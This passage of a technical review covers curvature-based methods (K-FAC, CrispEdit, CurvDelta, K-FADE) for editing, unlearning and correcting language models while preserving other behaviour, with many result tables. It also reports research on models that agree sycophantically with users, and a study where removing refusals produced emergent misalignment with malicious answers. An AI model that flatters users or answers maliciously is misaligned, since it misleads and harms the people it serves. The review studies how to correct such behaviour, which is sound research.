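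K-FAC was clearly better in the first four rows, and it lowered accuracy on the second dataset by at most about three points compared with no penalty. No method worked in the last two rows. The same model scored between 79% and 92% on all three datasets when it trained on them together, so the tasks don't need incompatible weights. McInerney and colleagues note that MedNorm is the smallest dataset, so the model took fewer training steps on it than on the data that followed. That can't be the whole explanation, because a convolutional network trained on the same data in the same order kept 74.6% on MedNorm with K-FAC after learning MedMentions, compared with 49.6% without a penalty. The researchers also conjecture that BERT's weights may depend on one another in more complicated ways that are harder to approximate.

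Shrinking the convolutional network's hidden size from 768 to 10 made it possible to compute the full Fisher matrix and see what K-FAC missed. The full matrix had large entries for interactions between layers, which K-FAC omits by design. K-FAC also failed to reproduce strong interactions within rows and within columns of a weight matrix.

Chen and Garner's comparison is the closest to an ordinary correction of a language model. They fine-tuned two of Meta's OPT models with rank-16 adapters and estimated the Fisher matrices from 20,000 samples of the original training data. They measured forgetting by perplexity on held-out samples of that data. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The table gives the results for MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and for WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

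| Fine-tuning data | Model | Before | No penalty | Uniform penalty | Diagonal | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | OPT-350M | 15.40 | 523.7 | 33.65 | 18.67 | 17.24 |
| MNLI | OPT-1.3B | 11.18 | 23.55 | 15.66 | 11.72 | 11.45 |
| WikiText-103 | OPT-350M | 15.40 | 31.74 | 20.61 | 16.87 | 16.08 |
| WikiText-103 | OPT-1.3B | 11.18 | 24.32 | 15.93 | 13.45 | 11.55 |

The diagonal approximation prevented most of the forgetting, and K-FAC removed about 40% to 80% of the remaining rise in average loss. Chen and Garner conclude that K-FAC's advantage is smaller in the larger model. That is true for MNLI and the other three classification tasks, but on WikiText-103 the gap grew from 0.79 to 1.90.

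The candidate penalty strengths were ten times apart, so a finer search might change some of the gaps. On MNLI with the smaller model, the diagonal approximation with a tenfold stronger penalty reached a perplexity of 16.88, better than K-FAC's 17.24, but its accuracy fell to 82.03%, compared with 84.21% for K-FAC. A fair comparison therefore has to match the methods on how well the model learned the new task, because perplexity alone can make either one look better.

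K-FAC also needs more data than the diagonal. When Chen and Garner estimated the matrices from only 20 samples, the diagonal worked as well as before, with a perplexity of 18.63 on the same test, but K-FAC's perplexity rose to 21.39. With 200 samples, K-FAC's perplexity was 17.60. A developer with only a few dozen preservation examples may therefore be better off with the diagonal.

### Does it pick out the right directions?

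Low-curvature projection depends mainly on the matrix ranking directions correctly, so that the projection removes the risky ones. If every curvature were ten times too small, the projection would still remove the same directions.

Ikram and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, an image classifier small enough for them to compute the exact matrices. They trained it to 99% accuracy on MNIST and then fine-tuned it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, while projecting out the high-curvature directions of the MNIST loss. They compared five ways of choosing those directions and varied the cut-off over a wide range. The exact Hessian (the full matrix of second derivatives of the loss) gave the best trade-off between the old task and the new one. The Gauss-Newton matrix did almost as well, and K-FAC and EK-FAC came reasonably close to the Gauss-Newton results.

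The fifth method, activation covariance, did much worse. It uses only the factor A, which describes the layer's inputs, and discards S, which describes what later layers respond to. It therefore blocks all changes to the layer's output on old inputs, even changes that would not affect the rest of the network. A large part of K-FAC's advantage in this test evidently comes from S.

The test was favourable to all five methods, because Ikram and colleagues recalculated the directions whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%. LeNet-5 also has only a few layers and no attention, so the test couldn't reveal errors specific to transformers.

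More evidence comes from influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions would change if it had trained without a particular example. They use the inverse of the curvature matrix, so they give most weight to low-curvature directions, which a projection leaves unconstrained. Hong and colleagues went from the exact Hessian to K-FAC one approximation at a time, in small networks that classified images of digits. For each step, they measured the added numerical error and how much the ranking of predicted effects worsened, checking the ranking by retraining on subsets of the data. The table gives each step's share of the total for an eight-layer network after 1,000 passes through the data.

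| Approximation step | Share of numerical error | Share of lost ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix | 0.04% | 5% |
| Drop interactions between layers | 8% | 47% |
| Use K-FAC's directions, with corrected curvatures (EK-FAC) | 51% | 9% |
| Use K-FAC's own curvatures | 41% | 39% |

Dropping the interactions between layers added little numerical error but caused almost half of the loss in ranking accuracy. That loss was small because all the methods scored similarly by this stage of training. After 100 passes, dropping the interactions caused 26% of the loss in ranking accuracy. The share of numerical error it caused grew with depth, from 7% in the shallowest network to 13% with eight layers. Hong and colleagues didn't test transformers, so the effect in a 32-layer model could be quite different.

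In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on GPT-2-type language models they had trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. To check that the models had learned a certain grammatical pattern or fact from the sentences containing it, they also trained versions without those sentences. K-FAC was the best of three methods at finding the relevant sentences for all four grammatical patterns, and a close second for facts. A method with no curvature correction was the worst.

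In Sindlinger and colleagues' test, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for one grammatical pattern contained it. For reflexive pronouns the figure was only 30%, whereas a simple keyword search found them every time. Many of the other high-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. The EK-FAC correction didn't clearly help, although it had in the small networks. Compressing the gradients before applying K-FAC may have hidden some of the benefit. The test ranks training examples rather than directions of weight change, so it is only indirect evidence for using K-FAC for projection.

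Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, measured how similar the Fisher matrices of different tasks were in the output layer of an image transformer. The similarity calculated from the two Kronecker factors was negatively correlated with the exact similarity, so it tended to put the pairs of tasks in the wrong order. This suggests that comparing K-FAC matrices to predict which behaviours a correction is most likely to damage could be worse than useless.

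### Does it give the right size of damage?

A limit such as ΔᵀFΔ ≤ 2ε requires the curvatures themselves to be accurate, but in Hong and colleagues' tests, K-FAC's curvatures were usually the largest source of numerical error, accounting for 35% to 70% of it depending on the network and the length of training. These errors are in the size of the curvature along directions that EK-FAC also uses.

In Ritter and colleagues' version of the penalty, the best penalty strength, λ, should be 1 if the approximation is accurate. On the 50 shuffled MNIST tasks, it was 3, which suggests that K-FAC understated the curvature. Part of the error may come from the Laplace approximation, which would be imperfect even with an exact matrix. Ritter and colleagues found the problem was worse with the diagonal approximation, for which no λ balanced old and new tasks well. In Chen and Garner's experiments, the best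 λ for K-FAC was 1,000,000 for the smaller model and 100,000 for the larger one, so a value tuned on one model can be badly wrong for another.

These errors are all much smaller than the gap between the measured KL and the K-FAC estimate in the CurvDelta test. Rare inputs with large gradients could explain part of that gap, since K-FAC would underestimate their curvature.

A developer who already has a finished update Δ can avoid the approximation, because computing ΔᵀFΔ for a single direction takes little compute. The program moves the weights a thousandth of the way along Δ, runs the preservation set through the original and shifted models, and records how fast each token's logit changes. Each position contributes to ΔᵀFΔ the variance of those rates over the vocabulary, weighted by the original model's probabilities. In the agree-or-dispute example, the rates are 1 for agreeing and 0 for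 disputing, so their variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is the Fisher entry found earlier.

This takes two forward passes over the preservation set and includes every interaction between weights, layers and tokens. The program should use 32-bit numbers, because rounding in the 16-bit formats common for language models could erase such a small change. Like shrinking a finished update, as proposed earlier, this method shows whether a mismatch with the measured KL comes from the K-FAC matrix or from the size of the update. Developers still need K-FAC to choose the update, since training has to compare a huge number of directions, but they don't have to rely on it to judge the result.

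## Do curvature constraints keep edits to language models local?

Curvature constraints have kept edits from damaging broad abilities such as school mathematics, but they are much less effective at protecting facts close to the edited ones. Most of the evidence comes from two projection methods, CrispEdit (February 2026) and the later CurvDelta, and it conflicts. In one CurvDelta experiment, CrispEdit changed the model's behaviour on preserved data more than unconstrained fine-tuning did.

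### Editing a layer as a lookup table

CrispEdit generalises an older fact-editing method that treats one matrix W in a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. When the model processes "the capital of Australia", the matrix receives an input vector k (the key) and returns Wk (the value), which helps the model produce "Canberra". To edit the fact, a program finds a value v that would produce the new answer, then solves for a change Δ that brings (W + Δ)k close to v.

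MEMIT, a widely used method of this kind, chooses the Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖².

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and new values of the edited facts. K₀ holds the keys of facts to preserve, usually 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. Apart from a constant, the second term is the K-FAC penalty with S replaced by the identity matrix. Like activation covariance in the LeNet-5 test, it does not account for what later layers respond to.

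Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, turn this penalty into a projection. Let R = V₁ − WK₁ be the error that the edit has to correct, and let Kₚ hold the keys of earlier edits. The two solutions are then

MEMIT: Δ = RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

AlphaEdit: Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

The projection P removes only those directions used by the preserved keys that are eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues above 0.01. If it removed every direction those keys use, ΔK₀ would be exactly zero, and the layer's output on them would not change, however large the edit was. The edited weight matrix has 14,336 inputs in LLaMA-3-8B, and the keys of 100,000 varied facts probably use every direction at least slightly.

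The protection is therefore partial. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, drawn from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false edits that also tests related facts. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. The score on related facts fell from 89.5 to 67.9 with AlphaEdit and to 51.6 with MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan repeated the AlphaEdit experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) and got 69.0. They also found that AlphaEdit's performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits but degraded after about 5,000, and that large-scale editing weakened general abilities and refusals.

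AlphaEdit also needs a subject to look up. A model's habit of agreeing with users can appear with any subject, so there is no obvious key to edit. CrispEdit needs only examples of the new behaviour and a loss function.

### How CrispEdit filters each gradient

CrispEdit is ordinary fine-tuning with an extra step between computing the gradient and updating the weights:

1. Before training, the program runs the original model over the preservation set, computes the K-FAC factors A and S for each matrix it will edit, and finds their eigenvectors, U_in and U_out.
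2. It multiplies every eigenvalue of S by every eigenvalue of A to get the curvature of each direction. It then marks directions for removal, starting with the highest curvature, until they account for a chosen fraction γ of the total.
3. For each batch of edits, it computes the gradient Q and rotates it into these directions: C = U_outᵀQU_in.
4. It sets the marked entries of C to zero, rotates the result back by computing U_outCU_inᵀ, and passes it to the optimiser.

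Suppose the eigenvalues of S are 10 and 0.1 and those of A are 5 and 0.01. The four directions have curvatures of 50, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001. With γ = 0.9, CrispEdit removes only the first, which accounts for 99% of the total, leaving the other three available for training.

Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit's rule, in its exact form, is a stricter special case of low-curvature projection. AlphaEdit requires a change ΔW to a single layer to satisfy ΔWa = 0 for every preserved input a, so the layer's output and the model's logits stay the same on those inputs. A change that doesn't affect the logits has zero curvature, so exact low-curvature projection would permit it too. The reverse doesn't hold, because low-curvature projection also permits changes to the layer's output that later layers cancel out.

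AlphaEdit's stricter, exact rule preserves the outputs for an edit of any size, whereas zero curvature protects them only while the quadratic approximation holds. The proof doesn't extend to the versions people run, which use cut-offs. For example, AlphaEdit's cut-off allows a direction in which the preserved inputs have only small components, even if later layers are extremely sensitive to it, whereas CrispEdit might remove that direction.

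### Three thousand factual edits

Ikram and colleagues applied CrispEdit to five feed-forward matrices of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, using Wikipedia text as the preservation set. They made 3,000 edits from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, and asked the edited model to answer in its own words. Another language model judged the answers. An edit counted as reliable if the edited model gave the new answer without contradicting or repeating itself.

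The table gives percentages. The first column of results is for prompts that included an instruction to answer the question, and the second is for prompts with only the question.

| Method | Reliable edits, with instruction | Reliable edits, question alone | GSM8K | IFEval | ARC-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.1 | 2.9 | 73.5 | 69.3 | 58.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 43.0 |
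| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 69.5 | 25.2 | 75.5 | 70.1 | 54.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 45.5 | 47.7 | 40.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 76.0 | 67.9 | 55.0 |
| CrispEdit, in rounds | 71.1 | 72.8 | 74.0 | 70.2 | 52.0 |
| Fine-tuning, in rounds | 3.6 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 19.4 | 40.5 |

More edits were reliable with CrispEdit than with plain fine-tuning, and it did much less damage to the model's other abilities. Each benchmark used 200 questions per task, so GSM8K scores have a standard error of about 3 points. CrispEdit's rise from 73.5 to 76.0 on GSM8K could therefore be chance, but fine-tuning's fall to 50.0 is too large for that.

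Preserving these abilities doesn't require curvature, since fine-tuning one well-chosen layer preserved them about as well as CrispEdit did. CrispEdit's projection made more of the edits work, and this advantage grew with the number of edits. With 10,000 edits, 77.4% were reliable under CrispEdit and 53.5% under one-layer fine-tuning, with GSM8K scores of 71.0 and 73.0. Under AlphaEdit, 0.3% were reliable and the GSM8K score was zero.

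Plain fine-tuning's low reliability is also partly a side effect of the edit. It scored 99.1% on an easier test, which gives the model the earlier tokens of the correct answer and checks only the next one. When the fine-tuned model wrote freely, it sometimes gave the right answer but didn't stop there. Asked about the status of a rare bird, it wrote "endangered species" over and over.

CrispEdit's lead over AlphaEdit is less consistent without the instruction. On CounterFact, 50.5% of AlphaEdit's edits were reliable, compared with 38.4% of CrispEdit's. On WikiBigEdit, a set of edits drawn from real changes to a knowledge base, the rates were 73.9% for AlphaEdit and 28.4% for CrispEdit. But AlphaEdit reduced GSM8K performance more on both datasets, so neither method was better overall.

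To make the edits in rounds, Ikram and colleagues split them into groups of 100. After each round, they computed K-FAC factors for the new edits and averaged them into the running factors, so that the next round would preserve earlier edits as well as the original abilities. This worked far better than fine-tuning in rounds, and the storage it needs doesn't grow with the number of rounds. But the results are sensitive to how they compute the factors. For reasons they aren't sure of, reliability fell from 71.1% to 12% when they used only the answers and not the questions, even though they used larger groups of edits.

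### Facts close to the edit

The benchmarks in the table test abilities that have little to do with the edited facts. CounterFact's related facts are a harder test of locality, and CrispEdit did poorly on them. Its score fell from 89.4 before editing to 55.2, compared with 69.1 for AlphaEdit and 47.9 for plain fine-tuning. CrispEdit therefore avoided less than a fifth of the damage that fine-tuning did to related facts, although it avoided nearly all of the damage to mathematical ability.

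This likely happened because the preservation set was general Wikipedia text. Directions that separate the Louvre from the Eiffel Tower matter for very few sentences, so their average curvature is low and the projection allows edits along them. The same could happen when correcting sycophancy, where general text may not preserve the model's agreement with true claims.

Even broad abilities declined in a smaller model. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 3,000 ZsRE edits with CrispEdit lowered IFEval from 48.3 to 32.8 and ARC-C from 52.0 to 42.0, while GSM8K stayed at about 58. The average loss over five benchmarks was 6.7 points, compared with 15.3 for fine-tuning. Ikram and colleagues put average degradation below 1% in the abstract of the conference version, but that figure fits the LLaMA results, where a gain on GSM8K offsets a loss on ARC-C.

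### How much do the settings matter?

The preservation set can be small. Ikram and colleagues repeated the ZsRE edits on LLaMA with preservation sets of different sizes, keeping γ fixed at 0.9.

| Preservation examples | Reliable edits, with instruction (%) | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain fine-tuning) | 46.8 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 57.5 | 48.8 |
| 50 | 69.8 | 74.0 | 68.3 |
| 100 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 68.1 |
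| 500 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
| 100,000 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 68.3 |

About 100 examples were enough to preserve the model's abilities in mathematics and instruction following, and the examples didn't have to be about either. Presumably most text depends on the same few highly sensitive directions, so a small sample reveals them. But 100 examples might not reveal the directions behind a rare behaviour, such as refusing a particular kind of dangerous request.

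Adding examples beyond 500 made the edits less reliable. A larger sample probably spreads the measured curvature over more directions, so the same γ removes more of them and leaves fewer for the edit to use.

The choice of γ matters more than Ikram and colleagues suggest. They describe the preservation of abilities as reasonably robust down to γ = 0.5. This is true for ZsRE, but on CounterFact, γ = 0.5 cut GSM8K to 43.5 and IFEval to 50.4. They reached 80.5% reliability on ZsRE with γ = 0.7, the best of the seven values they tried. At γ = 0.9, which they used for the other two datasets, reliability was 71.2%, almost the same as AlphaEdit's. The GSM8K advantage didn't depend on this choice, since the score was 73.0 even at γ = 0.9.

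### Why Adam can undo the projection

CrispEdit projects the gradient to remove directions likely to cause side effects. Plain gradient descent moves the weights along this projected gradient. Adam, which Ikram and colleagues used, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its size, so its steps can include directions that the projection removed.

Suppose preserved behaviour depends only on 0.1θ₁ + θ₂. A change proportional to (1, −0.1) leaves that behaviour intact because the two effects cancel. Adam's first step scales both entries to the same size, so a projected gradient of (1, −0.1) produces a step proportional to (1, −1). A step of (1, −1) changes 0.1θ₁ + θ₂ by −0.9, and 40% of its squared length lies along the direction that the projection had removed.

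CurvDelta avoids this by making the projection part of the model. In place of W, the model uses

W + P_out δ P_in,

where W stays frozen, training adjusts δ, and the projections P_out and P_in remove the highest-curvature eigenvectors of S and A. Adam can move δ in any direction, but only the safe part reaches the model. In the example, if δ moves by (1, −1), the weights move by about (1.09, −0.109), and 0.1θ₁ + θ₂ doesn't change. The same construction works with a low-rank adapter in place of δ, in a version called CurvLoRA.

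CurvDelta also removes more directions than CrispEdit. It applies γ to each factor separately and keeps a direction only if its curvature is low in both. In the earlier example with curvatures of 50, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001, CrispEdit keeps the last three and CurvDelta keeps only the last. Applying γ separately saves memory and computation because the program needs to store only the eigenvectors it removes, but it also discards some directions that would have been fairly safe.

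Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of building in the projection by comparing CurvDelta with a version that applied the same projections to the gradients before each Adam step. On the invented-authors task from their test of the theorem, CurvDelta forgot more convincingly at both learning rates they tried, but the model's general usefulness was only 0.2 to 0.5 points higher. Adam's distortion is therefore real, but it did little additional damage to preserved behaviour in this test.

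The choice of directions had a clearer effect. Xiao and colleagues replaced the low-curvature space with random or high-curvature directions, keeping the number of dimensions the same. At the highest learning rate, both replacements reduced the model's usefulness and produced weaker forgetting. Restricting the update is evidently not enough by itself, and the curvature estimate does identify safer directions.

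### Learning a new skill

Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned two base models on 100,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 104,000 coding examples. The preservation set was 256 samples of web text. The table gives average scores on two tests of the new skill and three tests of general knowledge. For mathematics, GSM8K is now one of the tests of the new skill.

| Method | Llama-2-7B maths: skill | Knowledge | Gemma-3-1B maths: skill | Knowledge | Llama-2-7B code: skill | Knowledge |
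|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 | 45.6 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 15.9 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.0 | 31.7 | 21.3 | 18.1 | 38.5 | 40.4 |
| Replay | 36.6 | 42.5 | 21.6 | 14.4 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
| LoRA | 34.2 | 32.3 | 20.4 | 15.6 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| CrispEdit | 36.0 | 36.9 | 19.0 | 23.4 | 39.3 | 40.3 |
| CurvDelta | 34.7 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 40.5 | 44.4 |
| CurvLoRA | 33.3 | 44.7 | 19.2 | 21.3 | 38.9 | 43.5 |

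CurvDelta kept more knowledge than plain fine-tuning in every case and learned nearly as much or slightly more. But on Llama-2-7B mathematics, simple replay, which mixes preservation examples into the training data, kept slightly more knowledge than CurvDelta (42.5 against 41.8) and learned more (36.6 against 34.7).

Replay was much less dependable on the smaller Gemma model, where it kept less knowledge than plain fine-tuning. One conjecture is that repeating the same 256 texts harmed a model of that size. On code, ordinary LoRA kept almost as much knowledge as CurvDelta without any curvature calculation. Developers should therefore try replay and LoRA before deciding they need a curvature constraint.

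CrispEdit's results were also mixed. It kept slightly more knowledge than CurvDelta on mathematics with Gemma, but no more than plain fine-tuning on code with Llama-2-7B.

### Conflicting results on unlearning

In the unlearning tests, the model has to forget some invented authors and still answer questions about the others. This resembles correcting a habit more than learning mathematics does, because the behaviour to change and the behaviour to preserve are similar. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to forget a tenth of the authors, plain fine-tuning cut its utility, a combined score for what it should retain, from 62.7 to 38.9. Utility was 42.0 with CrispEdit and 63.2 with CurvDelta.

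Xiao and colleagues measured the KL divergence on retained data for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table lists these figures beside the task scores, though the two may come from different training runs. Forget quality measures how closely the model resembles one that was never trained on data about the forgotten authors. It is the logarithm of a p-value, so scores closer to zero are better.

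| Method | KL on retained data | Forget quality | Probability of forgotten answers (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0 | −26.1 | 95.1 | 66.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.62 | −1.2 | 16.8 | 58.1 |
| CrispEdit | 0.75 | −0.9 | 19.2 | 61.5 |
| CurvDelta | 0.15 | −0.6 | 9.1 | 65.7 |
| LoRA | 0.043 | −10.9 | 23.4 | 65.8 |
| CurvLoRA | 0.013 | −2.3 | 13.4 | 66.6 |

CrispEdit had a higher KL than unconstrained fine-tuning, which seems to contradict its strong results on factual edits. But it also had higher utility, so some of the shifts that raised its KL probably didn't make its answers worse.

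The two papers also set different tasks. Ikram and colleagues changed only five matrices and tested abilities far from the edited facts, while in the unlearning test the retained authors are similar to the forgotten ones. CrispEdit's poor result on the unlearning test is consistent with its poor result on CounterFact's related facts, and neither result conflicts with its preservation of GSM8K.

It is less clear why CurvDelta did so much better on the same task. Building in the projection had little effect, which suggests that Adam isn't the main cause, although that comparison measured utility and forgetting, not KL. The extra directions that CrispEdit leaves open are a plausible alternative. A developer could check by projecting CrispEdit's finished update onto the directions it was supposed to use and measuring the KL again. A sharp fall in KL would mean that Adam was the main cause.

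Ordinary LoRA had a much lower KL than CurvDelta, but it also forgot far less convincingly, and a correction that hardly changes the target will usually look local. CurvLoRA is a fairer comparison with LoRA because both use adapters of the same rank. CurvLoRA forgot more than LoRA and had less than a third of the KL. This is the strongest evidence in either paper that curvature itself improves locality, beyond the effect of making a smaller update.

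The constraint can't make up for a poor training objective, though. When the objective only lowered the probability of the forgotten answers, plain fine-tuning reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's utility to zero. CurvDelta kept utility at 65.5, but forget quality was −228.7 because the model behaved nothing like one that had never seen the forgotten authors.

The near-perfect retention also does not extend to real text. When Xiao and colleagues made Llama-2-7B forget passages from books, CurvDelta lowered the model's score for retained knowledge from 69.1 to 55.8, while plain fine-tuning lowered it to 46.8. A model retrained without the passages scored 68.6. CurvDelta therefore prevented about 40% of the damage caused by fine-tuning. A LoRA method that avoids the main directions of the original weights, without measuring curvature, kept slightly more knowledge, with a score of 58.2.

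## Do the constraints work when the behaviour to be corrected is unsafe?

Curvature methods have removed most of the dangerous knowledge that tests could detect in a model and restored most of the refusals that fine-tuning had weakened, with modest losses of general ability. The experiments below did not try to correct habits such as sycophancy, which are probably harder to change, but they support some conclusions about habits, mainly about where side effects are likely to appear.

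### Why a habit may be harder to correct than a fact

A model uses a fact such as the capital of Australia only when the subject comes up. The weight directions behind it matter for very little of a general preservation set, so their average curvature is low and the constraint lets them change. But sycophancy can appear in a conversation about anything, so the directions that support it probably matter for much more of the text, and the constraint may keep them from changing.

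A careless choice of preservation set would protect the habit directly. Suppose 1% of the preserved prompts contain a mistaken claim, the original model agrees with such claims 90% of the time, and the correction lowers this to 10%. The KL on those prompts is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76,

which adds 0.0176 to the average. If the developer has set a limit of 0.02, a correction with no side effects at all would use up 88% of it. The developer can avoid this by removing mistaken claims from the preservation set, but first has to recognise them.

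The boundary of a habit is also vague. Someone removing knowledge can collect documents that contain it, but no such collection exists for the occasions when a model should defer to its user. The model shouldn't accept a false claim about a capital city, but it should usually accept what users say about their own symptoms and follow their style preferences even when it would have written something else. A few hundred examples can cover only some of these cases, and the model has to generalise to the rest.

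The behaviour to be corrected may also share mechanisms with behaviour worth keeping. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy and the willingness to learn from reliable sources shared about a third of their most important weights. Refusals may be entangled with other behaviour too. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained refusals out of models in narrow domains, including cybersecurity. They found that this could cause emergent misalignment, in which a model gives malicious answers to prompts unrelated to the training.

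Finally, a habit has to be replaced with a better response, not just removed. If a model writes nonsense when asked how to culture a virus, it has lost the dangerous knowledge, and most tests would count that as a success. But a model that writes nonsense when a user says Sydney is the capital of Australia has not been usefully corrected, because it should say that the capital is Canberra.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

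The most detailed test comes from McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. Their method, K-FADE, neither adds a penalty nor deletes directions. It computes the gradient g that raises the loss on dangerous text, divides it by the curvature of preserved behaviour, and moves the weights by

Δ = α (G + μI)⁻¹g / √(gᵀ(G + μI)⁻¹g).

G is a K-FAC or EK-FAC estimate of the Gauss-Newton matrix on the preservation set. The damping term μ stops the step from growing very large in directions where the estimated curvature is close to zero. In the earlier example of two weights with curvatures of 100 and 0.01, an equal gradient on both would move the second weight 10,000 times as far as the first, ignoring damping. Dividing by the square root keeps the estimated KL of each step at or just below α²/2, so the developer can set the size of the disturbance directly,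 which the penalty strength in EWC doesn't allow.

McKinney and colleagues applied K-FADE to Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model, and tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of knowledge useful in making weapons. They took four steps to remove biological knowledge and four to remove knowledge of cyberattacks. The preservation set was 4,000 passages from Wikipedia. For the last four steps, they added 4,000 passages of cybersecurity text that the model was supposed to retain.

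They compared K-FADE with two methods that don't use curvature. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on dangerous text while holding them steady on other text. ELM trains the model towards harmless answers and directly penalises KL on preserved text. In the table, MT-Bench is a conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of 10. The last column gives the average KL per token from the original model's answers to 30,000 everyday instructions.

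| Method | Biology (%) | Cyber (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 | 6.91 | 0.029 |

Random guessing would score 25%, so all three methods removed most of what the questions could measure. K-FADE did about as well as RMU on MMLU. Its clear advantage was a lower KL on everyday instructions, none of which had been used to estimate the curvature. The protection therefore extended to a kind of text that the preservation set didn't contain, which is encouraging for anyone who can only sample the behaviour they want to keep.

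K-FADE changed typical answers less than RMU did, but its worst cases were about as bad. Both methods made the model answer some prompts about viruses, hacking or cybersecurity with gibberish, and K-FADE's failures were concentrated in cell biology, virology and genetics. A biology student would notice those failures much more than a lower average KL. ELM had fewer extreme cases but damaged the model's programming ability, so it responded to simple C programs with irrelevant text. McKinney and colleagues found these failures by reading the answers with the highest KL.

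The step sizes also allow a rough check on the quadratic formula. K-FADE used α = 0.002 for the biology steps and 0.005 for the cyber steps. If all eight steps had pointed the same way and the curvature had stayed the same, the total estimated KL would have been

½ × (4 × 0.002 + 4 × 0.005)² ≈ 0.0004.

The measured figure was 0.029, about 70 times higher. Part of the gap must come from measuring on text other than the preservation set, and the program also recomputed the curvature at every step. The gap is much smaller than the factors of about a million in the CurvDelta test, but neither estimate would be safe to use as a limit.

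McKinney and colleagues also used the invented-authors benchmark, again with a tenth of the authors to forget. After a single K-FADE step, Llama-2-7B's answers about the forgotten authors were statistically hard to distinguish from those of a model that had never seen those authors (a p-value of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match). SimNPO, the strongest competing method that doesn't use curvature, reached 0.02. The table shows how the other answers changed, scored by their overlap with the reference answer.

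| Questions about | Retrained without the forgotten authors | SimNPO | K-FADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| World facts | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Real authors | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Invented authors to remember | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

K-FADE barely affected real authors, but the overlap for the invented authors it was meant to remember fell to about half. CrispEdit showed the same pattern on facts close to an edit, but its preservation set was general text, while K-FADE's consisted of the same authors it damaged. Including the right examples is evidently not always enough. K-FADE's figures are for the setting with the highest product of forgetting and overall usefulness, and a gentler step would probably have done less harm. The benchmark's combined utility score greatly understates the damage, at 0.57 compared with 0.61 for the retrained model.

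In a smaller test on Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well, but with a diagonal matrix, the answers meant to be preserved changed far more for the same amount of forgetting. In another small test, adding the dangerous text to the data used to estimate curvature generally made the side effects worse. The same concern applies to including mistaken claims in a preservation set for sycophancy.

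CrispEdit also seems to be evidence about knowledge, though its target isn't entirely clear. The February preprint tested only factual edits. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version adds safety unlearning, and in their lay summary Ikram and colleagues say the aim is for a model to decline questions about information it shouldn't have. They average the loss of ability across the editing benchmarks and safety tasks, so we can't tell from that figure whether the safety tasks were among the easy ones, or what happened to harmless questions on neighbouring subjects.

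Similar selectivity may be possible without a limit on KL. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* describes a method that finds the main directions in a layer's activations and output gradients, treats them as general-purpose, and removes them before computing the update. On Llama-3.1-8B, CIR reduced accuracy on dangerous biology questions 30 times more than an earlier method, Circuit Breakers, as measured after an attack meant to restore the knowledge. The directions it removes are closely related to the eigenvectors of K-FAC's two factors, A and S. K-FAC may therefore be useful here mainly because it finds directions that many behaviours share, and the exact curvature values may matter less.

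### Repairing the model after an edit

If the quadratic formula is unreliable for large changes, a developer could use it to propose an edit and then correct its mistakes using the model's actual outputs. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a method of this kind, PTP-U, in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*.

The program first sets a target for each fact by comparing how likely the answer is after a question that calls for the fact and after a matched question that leaves out the relevant relation. If the real question makes each token of the answer four times as likely as the matched one does, the edit has to bring that factor down to two. The program then looks for the weight change with the lowest K-FAC estimate of KL that meets these targets to a linear approximation. It makes the change in steps, starting with the attention matrices and recomputing the curvature before it changes the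 feed-forward ones. If a step's real effect differs too much from the predicted one, the program rejects it and tries a smaller step.

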